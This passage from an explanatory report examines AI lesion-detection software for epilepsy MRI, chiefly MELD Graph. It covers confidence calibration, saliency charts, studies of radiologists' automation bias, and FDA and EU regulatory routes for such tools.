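In the Berlin comparison of MELD Graph and 3D-nnUNet, Dell'Orco and colleagues suggest that MELD Graph's marks may have influenced the neuroradiologist to accept two extra lesions, neither of which fitted the child's seizures or EEG. That would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one should reject it based on one's own judgement or the evidence. Alternatively, both lesions may be real but unrelated to the seizures. There is no way to tell without a tissue sample or recordings from implanted electrodes.

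### What a MELD Graph report contains

For each cluster, MELD Graph's report gives a location, a confidence score and a chart of the measurements behind the prediction. It shows the location on a drawing of the cortex and on the patient's own T1-weighted scan. A second colour marks the 20% of points in the cluster that contributed most to the prediction.

The chart shows how far each measurement at those points departs from normal, as a z-score. It also shows the measurement's "saliency", meaning how much it influenced the prediction. Ripart and colleagues calculate this with a method called integrated gradients:

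$$\text{saliency}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's score, $x_i$ is the patient's value for measurement $i$, and $x'_i$ is a neutral starting value. The method moves all the measurements gradually from the neutral values to the patient's and adds up how much of the change in score is due to each one. Pink bars mark measurements that raised the score, and green bars mark those that lowered it.

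One example in the paper is a lesion in the precuneus, on the inner surface of the parietal lobe, marked with 93% confidence. The chart shows a blurred border, thick cortex and an abnormal FLAIR signal as the reasons for the mark. A radiologist can look for all three on the ordinary images.

The developers have described the confidence score in two ways. The paper takes the highest score among the most influential points, while Ripart's 2026 talk defines it as the average over all points in the cluster. A cluster with one point at 0.9 and three at 0.3, for example, has a maximum of 0.9 but an average of 0.45. A clinician who reads "90%" needs to know which definition was used.

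### What the confidence score means

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the program is right. Of all the marks with a confidence of about 70%, roughly 70% should be on a lesion. To measure this, researchers sort the marks into bands by confidence and compare each band's average confidence with the share that were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of marks in each band:

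$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share correct}_b-\text{average confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of marks in band $b$ and $N$ is the total. Here is an invented example with 100 marks:

| Band | Marks | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 20% | 6 (12%) | 8 points | 0.04 |
| Middle | 30 | 50% | 12 (40%) | 10 points | 0.03 |
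| High | 20 | 85% | 14 (70%) | 15 points | 0.03 |
| All | 100 | | 32 | | 0.10 |

MELD Graph's ECE is also 0.10, which its developers describe as well calibrated. That is fair as an average, but as the example shows, a model with the same ECE can have a larger error among its high-confidence marks, which clinicians are most likely to act on.

The experts in the public benchmark were about as well calibrated. They rated their confidence in each location from 0 to 10, and their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.11. Their calibration seems to have been worse on the hard set of scans, where their confidence fell less than their detection rate. Across all 85 patients, their average confidence was 7.5 and they found 68% of the lesions. On the hard set, their average confidence was 6.2 and they found 49%.

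A program's score can go wrong in a similar way when it moves to a clinic where fewer people have an FCD. Suppose that researchers test a program on 200 people, half of whom have one, and that it makes 50 marks with a confidence of 70%, of which 35 are correct. A clinic then runs it on another 200 people, of whom only 40 have an FCD. If the program behaves the same way in each kind of person, the marks with that score divide up like this:

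| | Test group | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| People with an FCD | 100 | 40 |
| People without an FCD | 100 | 160 |
| Correct marks | 35 | 14 |
| False marks in people with an FCD | 5 | 2 |
| False marks in people without an FCD | 10 | 16 |
| Share of marks correct | 70% | 44% |

The report would still print 70%. Nothing in the scan tells the program how common FCD is among the people being scanned.

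This matters for MELD Graph because 57% of the people in its main test group had an FCD. The developers also arranged for a third of the hemispheres used in training to contain one. In a clinic where one person in five has an FCD, only about one hemisphere in ten contains one. A hospital could correct the scores with its own results, but it would first need a good number of patients in whom surgery or SEEG had shown whether an FCD was present.

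Within one patient, the scores are still a sensible guide to which mark to check first. Ripart and colleagues also suggest that users choose their own cut-off, and that a specialist review even low-confidence marks in a difficult MRI-negative patient. That advice seems right for the patients who most need help. The three lesions that MELD Graph marked and five experts had missed scored between 7% and 45%, so a reader who ignored everything below 50% would have missed all three. But many false marks score in that range too, and a score of 7% gives little reason to believe any one mark.

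### Whether explanations expose a false mark

*Enhanced detection of subtle cortical abnormalities in focal epilepsy*, the 7-tesla study from Florence, argues that MELD's feature charts allow a direct comparison with what a radiologist sees. This is true in one respect, because the charts show the reader which feature to check. If the FLAIR signal led to the detection, the reader can look at the FLAIR image, where an artefact may be obvious. If cortical thickness did, the reader can check whether the software drew the cortical border in the wrong place.

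Often, though, the chart will look much the same for a false mark as for a true one. The program marks a place because its measurements look abnormal, so the chart will show abnormal measurements whether or not the tissue is dysplastic. The chart shows why the program made the mark, but a clinician who takes it as further evidence of a lesion is counting the same measurements twice.

Ripart's talk shows how persuasive the format could be. Ripart presents the scan of an 18-year-old man with drug-resistant epilepsy, first as ordinary images, then as surface measurements and finally as a MELD Graph report, and asks the audience along the way how confident they are that they know where the lesion is. This works well as teaching, but a good test of the report would use false clusters as well as asking about confidence. Half the readers would see only the marked location, and the other half would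 also see the score and the chart. If the second group rejected more false clusters without rejecting more true ones, the explanation would be helping.

The closest experiment comes from general radiography. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants first interpreted an image on their own, then received the AI's verdict and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). The heatmap evidently didn't prevent wrong verdicts from misleading some participants, but these figures combine the effects of both kinds of feedback, so they can't show whether the heatmap itself improved or reduced accuracy.

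Clinicians can also take reassurance from AI output instead of checking the image again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, examined why radiology residents reading mammograms revised their assessments after seeing AI output. Residents sometimes changed their classification because they had looked again and found something they had missed. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

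### Accepting wrong advice

The closest experiment to FCD detection had radiologists look for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that are also subtle on MRI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists each read the same 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial program's marks and once without. Ten of the scans had at least one false mark.

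| Readers (3 in each group) | Falsely marked sites rated "certainly no aneurysm", without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The inexperienced readers also recommended follow-up MRI for 21 of these sites with AI, compared with 9 without it. Their willingness to follow the software's marks misled them here, but it also helped them find real aneurysms. Their detection rate rose from 69% to 100%, the largest gain of any group, while the more experienced groups were already close to the maximum.

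The experiment probably encouraged more trust than routine work would, because the researchers began by showing everyone five correct marks. Half of the scans had a false mark, a rate that would be high for many products but is realistic for MELD Graph, which marks something in about half of people without a known lesion.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions. The 27 radiologists received suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. These gaps overstate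 the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions will have raised the 82% and 80% figures.

Perhaps experts coped better with the aneurysms because the false marks were on structures they could recognise, such as a looping vessel or the normal widening where a branch begins. Choosing a mammogram category is more a matter of degree, as is judging a faint blurring of the cortex, so the mammography result is more worrying for epilepsy.

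The effect was smaller in pathology. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that faulty AI advice led people to abandon a correct assessment of tissue in about 7% of cases. People relied on the advice more under time pressure and less if they had more professional experience.

Wrong advice can also change what doctors do without changing what they believe. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, residents received incorrect risk estimates for breast images. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI. An epilepsy team could similarly add an electrode at a spot the AI marked, even if nobody on the team believes the mark is right, because adding it feels safer than leaving it out.

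Human advice has similar effects, so removing the software would not free clinicians from influence. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which doctors received advice written by people, some of it labelled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made the doctors less accurate whatever the label. Dell’Orco and colleagues note that some subjectivity is also unavoidable at epilepsy conferences, where several experts discuss a difficult scan.

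### Ignoring correct advice

Doctors also dismiss advice they should take. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists AI predictions, contextual information about the patient, or both. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the predictions didn't. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves, although both came from the same image.

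The AI in that experiment gave probabilities. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found similar neglect when the AI gave a plain recommendation, which is closer to a mark on a scan.

Treating the two as independent could easily mislead an epilepsy team. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 50% chance that a blurred patch is a dysplasia, and the program then marks it. If the program marks 70% of real lesions and 14% of harmless patches, the chance of dysplasia rises to

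$$\frac{70}{70+14}\approx 83\%$$

But the program responds to blurring too. Among harmless patches that look blurred enough to worry a radiologist, it might mark 45%, and then the chance rises only to

$$\frac{70}{70+45}\approx 61\%$$

Although the percentages are invented, they illustrate a real pattern. When a radiologist and a program agree after reading the same T1-weighted scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. An EEG that points to the same place is stronger evidence because it measures the brain's electrical activity rather than its structure.

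Neglect is a particular risk when most of a program's marks are false. In a clinic where one patient in five has an FCD, most of the patients MELD Graph flags would not have one. A radiologist who checks dozens of marks and finds normal cortex under nearly all of them may start to dismiss marks quickly, including one over the subtle lesion the software was run to find.

In a 2023 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is usually better to give a case to a person or to AI alone than to a person assisted by AI. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the paper, made a similar argument in a 2025 editorial with the cardiologist Eric Topol. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," he says in a 2025 press release from the Radiological Society of North America. One of their proposals is to have AI handle some scans alone, radiologists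 handle others, and the two work together on the rest, according to *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'* in Radiology Business.

That division doesn't suit FCD because the programs miss too many lesions to clear a scan alone and make too many false marks to diagnose FCD alone. It is more practical for the radiologist to finish reading the scan before the marks appear.

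### Why a false FCD mark is hard to reject

Only SEEG or surgery can give a firm answer about a possible FCD, often years later, and many patients never have either. By contrast, a radiologist who doubts an aneurysm can look at the vessel from another angle or ask for an angiogram, and a suspicious breast lesion can be biopsied.

Epilepsy teams get little feedback on how they judge the software's marks, because they rarely find out which of the marks they dismissed were real lesions. Years of using the software may therefore do little to improve their judgement. By contrast, a clinician who accepts a false aneurysm mark may learn of the mistake within weeks and trust the next mark less.

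Radiologists often can't tell from the image whether a mark is correct. If the cortex under a mark looks normal, the mark may be false, or the lesion may be one that experts can't see. The software is most useful when it marks a lesion of this kind, but to the radiologist that mark looks the same as a false one. The experience that helped Kim's radiologists recognise a looping vessel may help less here.

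The effort needed to check the output may also affect how clinicians use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. Checking an FCD mark properly means opening several image sets and inspecting the computed surfaces. Whether clinicians who skip these checks accept or dismiss the mark probably depends on the setting. A busy radiologist may dismiss it, whereas a surgical team that badly wants a target may accept it.

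Epilepsy surgery has safeguards that a single reader in an experiment lacks. The assessment takes months, several specialists discuss the findings, and surgeons don't operate on the basis of an AI mark alone. Participants in the pathology experiment relied on AI more under time pressure, so a slow process should help. But an error can also spread through a case conference. If the radiologist presents a marked spot as "a subtle dysplasia" without mentioning that the AI marked it, the others will take it for an independent expert finding.

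### Trust and legal responsibility

The nine radiologists in Kim's study gave the aneurysm software a median of 4 out of 5 for helpfulness. Many assumed that the maker of a commercial product must have tuned it to miss very few aneurysms, and worried little about any it had left unmarked. Assuming the same of an FCD program would be a serious mistake, since MELD Graph misses around three in ten known lesions.

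Two of the nine said they would feel obliged to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of an AI finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. Comments from nine people at one hospital can't show how common these views are. But the pressure they describe doesn't come from misreading the image, and better explanations won't remove it. A hospital could reduce it by agreeing in advance who may dismiss a mark and what they should write down.

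### Reading practices

The first step is to tell the radiologist where the seizures seem to start. Wehner, Weckesser and colleagues (2021), in *Factors influencing the detection of treatable epileptogenic lesions on MRI*, tested whether this helps by having 111 doctors at medical conferences read up to 12 scans each in an hour. Half of the scans came with a hypothesis based on the patient's seizures and EEG, and the researchers randomly assigned the sets of scans. With a hypothesis, the doctors found 36% of focal cortical dysplasias (FCDs) instead of 23%. Detection of hippocampal sclerosis or inflammation of the same region rose from 50% to 78%. False alarms on scans without a lesion did not increase.

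Readers found 15 more focal cortical dysplasias (FCDs) when they were given a hypothesis. This is some of the best evidence for any reading practice, and the gain is similar in size to the one promised for software, but it varied by specialty. Neurologists accounted for nine of the 15 additional FCDs, while epileptologists found nine of 22 with or without the hypothesis. Because the hypotheses matched the lesions, the study doesn't show what happens when the hypothesis is wrong.

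The radiologist should then read the scan without the marks and write down the result. Urbach's neuroradiologist worked in this order, while Kim's radiologists looked at the marks first. No experiment described here compared the two orders directly. Reading first makes it possible to see whether the radiologist's answer changes after viewing the marks. It also means that a blank AI report can't lead the radiologist to stop searching early, because the search is already finished. It doesn't prevent automation bias, since participants in the radiography experiment had committed to an answer before they saw the AI feedback and still became less accurate when it was wrong.

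Urbach and colleagues insist that readers confirm each mark by checking that the usual signs of FCD are visible on the ordinary images. That rule would reject many false marks, but also any real lesion that no one can see. Cluster size may help a little in telling correct marks from false ones. In their patients, the typical correct cluster measured 0.53 millilitres and the typical false one 0.04. The best cut-off, 0.05 millilitres, came from only 15 dysplasias, and they warn against treating it as a fixed limit.

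It also helps to show the scan to a second expert without the mark. If the second expert picks out the same place, the mark can't have influenced them. If they don't, the lesion may still be real, since experts working alone missed about a third of the lesions in Bonn.

Comparing each cluster with the EEG and symptoms has more direct support. In Berlin, this check counted against all but one of MELD Graph's 25 unconfirmed marks, and against both extra lesions the neuroradiologist had accepted. However, Dell'Orco and colleagues didn't report the same check for the 24 correct marks, so it isn't clear how many real lesions rejecting every cluster that fails it would miss. The check also can't help when the EEG doesn't indicate a location, as in the child from Tashkent.

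The neurologist should name the suspected region before seeing the software's marks. Otherwise, they can easily find a reason why a vague EEG fits whichever lobe the software marked.

Finally, the hospital should keep a record of how the AI affects clinicians' decisions. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, recommends storing the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision, and counting changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. For FCD, the right answer may not be known for years, and for some patients it will never be known. But once a few dozen patients have had SEEG or surgery, the record would show whether the AI's marks had improved the team's decisions or only made the team more confident in them.

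## What the US regulator requires of imaging software

Most companies need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling software that analyses medical scans. The evidence the FDA requires depends on what the company says the software is for. The Belgian company icometrix has taken two brain MRI products through FDA review. It submitted evidence that icobrain, which it markets for epilepsy as icobrain ep, measures brain structures accurately. For icobrain aria, which is meant to detect side effects of Alzheimer's drugs, it also tested whether radiologists find more of these side effects with the software than without it. Neither application included evidence that patients fare better when the software is used.

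### When software counts as a device

US law defines a medical device by its purpose. The definition, quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, covers software "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions". A program that measures cortical thickness to study ageing may therefore not count as a device, but the same program becomes one if its maker offers it for finding FCD.

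In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises doctors. To qualify, the software must meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a laboratory test signal, or a pattern or signal from a recording system.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
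- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Software must meet every condition to be exempt, and MELD Graph fails one because it analyses MRI scans. Its developers could argue that its charts and saliency scores go some way towards meeting the last condition, but that wouldn't make it exempt. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, lists measuring an image and identifying abnormal structures among the functions that fail, and having an expert check every mark doesn't change this.

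FDA is less strict with software that works from written findings. In one of the guidance's examples, a program turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a suggested diagnosis, and FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it. FDA would regulate the program if it analysed the image itself. By the same reasoning, FDA probably would not enforce the rules against a program that read the written MRI and EEG reports and suggested where to look for an FCD. It probably would regulate a program that analysed the EEG recording, because it treats the similar traces from heart monitors as patterns, and software that analyses patterns falls under the device rules.

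The 2026 guidance relaxed some of the agency's earlier positions, but not this one. For *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey interviewed Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, who expected the guidance to have little effect on traditional radiology AI.

### Clearance by comparison

Most imaging software reaches the US market through a 510(k) application, in which the company has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called a predicate. If FDA agrees, it "clears" the product. "Approval" is a separate and more demanding process for the riskiest devices, though even icometrix described an earlier, cleared version of icobrain as "approved" in its 2019 application.

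If a new kind of product has no suitable predicate, its maker can submit a De Novo request. FDA then assesses the product on its own evidence and sets "special controls", the requirements for later products of that kind. Those products can use the first one as their predicate.

eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, lists the categories of radiology device. Six of them matter here, and the last column gives a hypothetical use of each in epilepsy:

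| Category | Regulation | What the software does | Possible use in epilepsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image management and processing | 892.2050 | Displays, outlines or measures structures | Measure each hippocampus |
| Quantitative imaging with a change control plan | 892.2055 | Measures with machine learning, under a plan for updates | The same, with planned retraining |
| Diagnosis of suspected cancer | 892.2060 | Assesses whether a lesion looks cancerous | Assess a suspected tumour |
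| Medical image analyser | 892.2070 | Marks possible abnormalities | Mark unusual cortex |
| Triage and notification | 892.2080 | Brings selected scans to a reader's attention sooner | Send a scan for early expert review |
| Detection and diagnosis | 892.2090 | Marks abnormalities and characterises them | Mark a possible FCD and estimate how likely it is |

### Two products from one company

The FDA cleared icobrain as image-processing software (FDA, 2019) and icobrain aria as detection and diagnosis software (FDA, 2024). Icobrain aria looks for amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA), which are swelling and small bleeds that can follow treatment with certain Alzheimer's drugs. Icometrix wrote the summaries that accompany both clearance letters.

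| | icobrain, 2019 (K192130) | icobrain aria, 2024 (K240712) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Label, display and measure the volume of brain structures | Help trained radiologists detect, assess and characterise ARIA |
| Intended patients | No disease named | People with Alzheimer's disease taking an anti-amyloid antibody |
| Predicate | An earlier version of icobrain | OsteoDetect, which finds wrist fractures on X-rays |
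| Main test data | 463 MRI and 618 CT datasets | Pairs of MRI scans from 199 patients |
| Reference standard | Simulated or hand-labelled volumes, plus repeat scans to test consistency | Experts' outlines for the software alone, and a consensus of three experts for the reader study |
| Main MRI result | Average correlation of 0.91 between the compared measurements | Radiologists detected ARIA significantly better with the software |
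| Reader study | None reported | 16 radiologists, with and without the software |

One of icobrain's MRI reports gives the volume of bright spots beside the cortex on FLAIR, the volume of each hippocampus and the asymmetry between the two hippocampi. This is presumably the epilepsy report, but the summary doesn't mention epilepsy. The people in the tests were healthy or had Alzheimer's disease, multiple sclerosis, a brain injury or depression. The 0.91 is also an average over many experiments, so it doesn't show how accurately the software measures the hippocampus in particular.

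AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, described the product very differently, announcing that the FDA had cleared icobrain ep "for epilepsy detection on MRI" and that the software helps to detect subtle cortical abnormalities. It also wrongly reported that the asymmetry measurements indicate whether a patient has intractable (drug-resistant) epilepsy, which doctors establish by trying medicines.

The measurements may still be useful. Hippocampal asymmetry is a good sign of HS, and a radiologist could reasonably use icobrain's figure to look for it. But icometrix did not ask FDA to clear a claim that the software detects HS or FCD, and it reported no test of either. A hospital that buys it for epilepsy has evidence that the volumes are accurate, and has to look elsewhere for evidence on diagnosis. (The product's European certificate comes under separate rules.)

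### What the reader study measured

On its own, icobrain aria flagged 94% of patients with swelling and correctly left 67% of those without it unflagged. It found 69% of the individual swellings, with an average of 0.7 false marks per patient. These figures are not obviously better than those of the FCD detectors. MELD Graph, for example, finds about 70% of known lesions and leaves 56% to 60% of its developers' controls unmarked. The conditions are too different for a close comparison, but the FDA evidently doesn't insist on a low false-alarm rate if radiologists perform better overall with the software.

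To test that, 16 radiologists read all 199 cases both with and without the software, which makes 6,368 readings. The main outcome was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, counting ties as half:

$$\text{AUC}=P(X_1>X_0)+\tfrac12 P(X_1=X_0)$$

Here $X_1$ and $X_0$ are the reader's ratings for the two patients. For swelling, the average AUC rose from 0.822 to 0.873. Sensitivity rose from 70.9% to 86.5%, and for mild swelling from 47.2% to 70.2%. The typical reading was 13 seconds faster.

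But specificity fell from 91.7% to 83.0%, so the share of unaffected patients with a false alarm doubled. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how many patients have swelling. In the study 62% did, because icometrix deliberately included extra cases of ARIA. The same rates would give quite different results in a hypothetical clinic where 20% do:

| Average reader | Study: without software | Study: with software | Clinic of 100: without software | Clinic of 100: with software |
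|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with swelling correctly identified | 87 of 123 | 106 of 123 | 14 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| False alarms | 6 of 76 | 13 of 76 | 7 of 80 | 14 of 80 |
| Share of positive readings that are correct | 93% | 89% | 68% | 56% |

In the study, the software produced about 19 extra correct findings for every seven extra false alarms. In the clinic, it would produce three extra correct findings for every seven extra false alarms. AUC doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't change with the share of patients affected.

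Icometrix concludes that automation bias is very unlikely to leave patients worse off, but the fall in specificity suggests that readers accepted some false marks. The company's better argument is that these patients have regular MRI scans, so doctors can correct a mistake at the next one. That argument would be harder to apply to epilepsy surgery, where a team might put an electrode into the brain because of a false mark.

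The test patients were not in the training set, but both groups came from trials of the same drug, aducanumab. The summary doesn't say that the two groups came from different hospitals, so the test may not count as external validation in the strict sense, even though the scans came from more than 100 sites in 20 countries.

If a scan is missing or doesn't meet the required settings, icobrain aria withholds that part of the result and prints a warning. This safeguard would have prevented some of the faults in research software.

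### The route an FCD detector would probably take

Judging by the two clearances and the wording of the categories, clearance as image-processing software would probably not be enough for a tool like MELD Graph, because its marks with confidence scores go beyond measurement. The diagnosis-only category doesn't seem to fit either, since eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* limits it to cancer.

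That leaves two categories. The software might qualify as a medical image analyser if its maker claimed only that it points out unusual cortex for a radiologist to inspect. However, the examples in AGORA's *Medical image analyzer*, a copy of the regulation, are breast lesions, lung nodules and tooth decay, so a brain lesion would fit poorly. If the software's report named FCD and gave a probability, the detection and diagnosis category would fit better.

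Icobrain aria could then serve as the predicate, since it also marks abnormalities on brain MRI. The maker would have to persuade FDA that FCD raises no different questions of safety. Icometrix did this with a wrist-fracture program as its predicate, which suggests that the disease and the type of image can differ widely from the predicate's. But because FCD marks can influence brain surgery, FDA might ask the maker to file a De Novo request.

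Makers in either category should expect to run a reader study. *From X-Rays to AI*, a review of US radiology rules, reports that regulators often want every reader to read every case, because readers vary so much. FDA gives its detailed advice on these studies in guidance for detection-only software. Its *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* expressly excludes products that also diagnose, but icometrix followed the companion guidance on reader studies anyway.

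AID-HS, the research program for HS, produces growth charts, which are measurement, and probabilities of HS, which are much closer to diagnosis. A company could remove the probabilities and perhaps get the rest cleared without a reader study, although doctors would still use the report to judge whether a patient has HS. The rules therefore give companies a reason to claim fewer uses for a product than they expect customers to make of it.

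The reference standard would be the hardest part for FCD. If it were an expert consensus, as in the ARIA study, correct marks on lesions the experts couldn't see would count as false alarms. Software could still pass by helping general radiologists find lesions that experts already see. That would be useful, since less experienced doctors found far fewer lesions than experts did in the Bonn study. But a specialist centre would learn little from such a result about patients whose scans its own experts had read as normal. To claim that the software finds lesions experts miss, a maker would need tissue or SEEG results, which take years to collect.

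### Checking a product's clearance

Neither icometrix clearance covers detecting FCD or HS, and an article in Practical Neurology found no approved product among the FCD tools it reviewed. The FDA may still have cleared one that the article did not cover. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025 alone.

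FDA's list of AI devices may omit a cleared product, because FDA compiles it mainly by looking for AI-related terms in each product's summary or classification. icobrain's 2019 summary, for example, contains none. It is safer to ask the company for its 510(k) number, look up the summary and read the intended use. If the summary gives the category as 892.2050, FDA has cleared the product to process or measure images, even if the company advertises it for finding lesions.

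### Retraining under a change control plan

A company normally has to apply again if it changes a cleared product in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI developers, who want to retrain their software as they collect more scans. A predetermined change control plan lets FDA review future changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) calls for a description of the planned changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

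The FDA gives the example of software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays. The company's plan covers retraining the software on new images, raising its sensitivity to a stated level and making it work with more X-ray machines. If the new version passes the tests in the plan, the company can release it without another application. Training the software to find collapsed lungs as well would require a new application, even if the new function is just as accurate.

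For a hypothetical FCD detector, the company might plan to retrain on more type I lesions. It would promise to raise sensitivity without adding false marks, and to test the new version on tissue-confirmed cases that it had kept apart. Applying FDA's examples gives these results:

| What happens | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The new version passes the planned test | The company can release it |
| The new version fails the planned test | The company cannot release it |
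| Too few patients have tissue results, so the company uses experts' outlines instead | New application |
| The company adds detection of HS | New application |
| The company extends the software to children younger than the intended patients | New application |

The third row follows the FDA's example of ventilator software whose maker had to change the reference standard. This rule would affect FCD developers more than most, because they can't predict how many patients will have surgery. The rule is still sensible, since a program can appear to improve just because its makers switched to a more lenient test.

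The plan should also explain how the company will tell users about changes in performance and known faults. The FDA suggests that the company consider whether it can restore an earlier version if an update goes wrong.

### Guidance and monitoring at the end of 2026

FDA's guidance documents set out what the agency recommends, and companies can usually meet the underlying legal requirements in other ways. The documents that matter most for imaging AI are at different stages:

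| Subject | Latest position |
|---|---|
| Decision-support exemption | Final guidance, January 2026 |
| Change control plans | Final guidance, August 2025 |
| AI devices from design to use, including monitoring | Draft since January 2025 |
| Clinical evaluation of software devices | FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance in January 2026 |
| Generative AI devices | Discussion paper, August 2026 |

FDA has not finalized its guidance that covers monitoring. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October the agency made finishing it a top priority for the fiscal year that ends in September 2027. The year before, it was on the second-priority list. The draft recommends that companies describe in their applications how they will track performance after sale, according to 24x7's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance for AI-Enabled Devices*.

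Both icometrix letters already require the company to report adverse events and follow the quality rules for manufacturers. The company also committed, in its icobrain aria application, to monitoring for higher rates of false results in ordinary use, because it had tested the software only on people who qualified for drug trials.

Adverse event reports would probably reveal few of an FCD detector's mistakes. A patient whose lesion the software missed continues to have seizures, and nobody may connect them with a negative report from years earlier. The American College of Radiology (2026) commented on a proposal to relax FDA review. Its conditions, listed in AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*, include requiring companies to take part in independent registries. A registry for FCD would have to follow patients through surgery to be of much use.

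Few university teams can afford to act as manufacturers of their own software. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. MELD Graph might not fit such rules neatly, because its developers give it to hospitals around the world.

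### Whether clearance shows a benefit to patients

Harrison.ai, a company that makes radiology AI, proposed letting manufacturers skip FDA's 510(k) review for detection, diagnosis and triage software under certain conditions, with their own plans for monitoring products after sale. FDA refused on 1 April 2026, partly on the grounds that doctors can't always tell when the software is wrong. In mammography, it noted, a doctor may need a biopsy to tell a true mark from a false one. In FCD, a doctor may need tissue from brain surgery to do so.

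FDA also reported that, over several years, it had put on hold every application it eventually cleared under one detection-software code. The reasons always included problems with the test methods or results, although many of the companies already had similar products cleared. The agency was defending its own role, but this is still good evidence that review catches weak testing.

Better testing does not necessarily mean that patients benefit, however. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) opposed relying on earlier clearances and noted that prospective trials of AI devices "remain relatively lacking". Icometrix's ARIA study was retrospective and showed that radiologists detect more swelling with the software. The company reasoned that earlier detection would let doctors adjust treatment sooner, which is plausible because a doctor who sees swelling can suspend the drug.

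Finding an FCD leads less directly to treatment. In a reader study, the software would get credit whenever it helped a radiologist find a lesion on the scan, including lesions the surgical team would have located from the EEG or PET. In the London SEEG study, the team had already planned an electrode at three of the four correctly marked sites. An FCD detector could therefore do well enough in a reader study to get clearance and still change very few operations at an experienced centre.

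## European and British rules, and the use of uncertified research software

A company that wants to sell FCD detection software in the European Union needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess medical devices. The software would also count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, although the Act's main duties for medical devices don't start until 2 August 2028. Neither the EU's medical device law nor the AI Act deals clearly with the most common situation in epilepsy, in which a hospital downloads free research software and uses its results in a patient's care. This use usually isn't research, and it may not qualify for the exemption that lets hospitals make their own devices.

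### How the EU classifies diagnostic software

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), has applied since May 2021. As under US law, whether software counts as a medical device depends on the purpose its maker intends. The label, instructions, advertising and public statements all count as evidence of that purpose. A "research only" notice may therefore not exempt software that the same team also promotes for patient care.

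Rule 11 sets the class of software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class depends on the worst that such a decision may lead to:

| Possible result of a decision based on the software | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible harm to health | III |
| Serious harm to health, or a surgical operation | IIb |
| Anything less | IIa |

Only class I software can go on sale without review by a notified body, and little diagnostic software falls in that class under Rule 11. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy on device regulation, argues that the rule could weaken innovation in Europe.

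An FCD detector seems to belong in class IIb, because its marks help a team decide whether and where to operate. A strict assessor could argue for class III, since an electrode placed at a false mark can cause a fatal bleed. A manufacturer could argue for class IIa, saying that the software only points to a spot and a radiologist makes the diagnosis.

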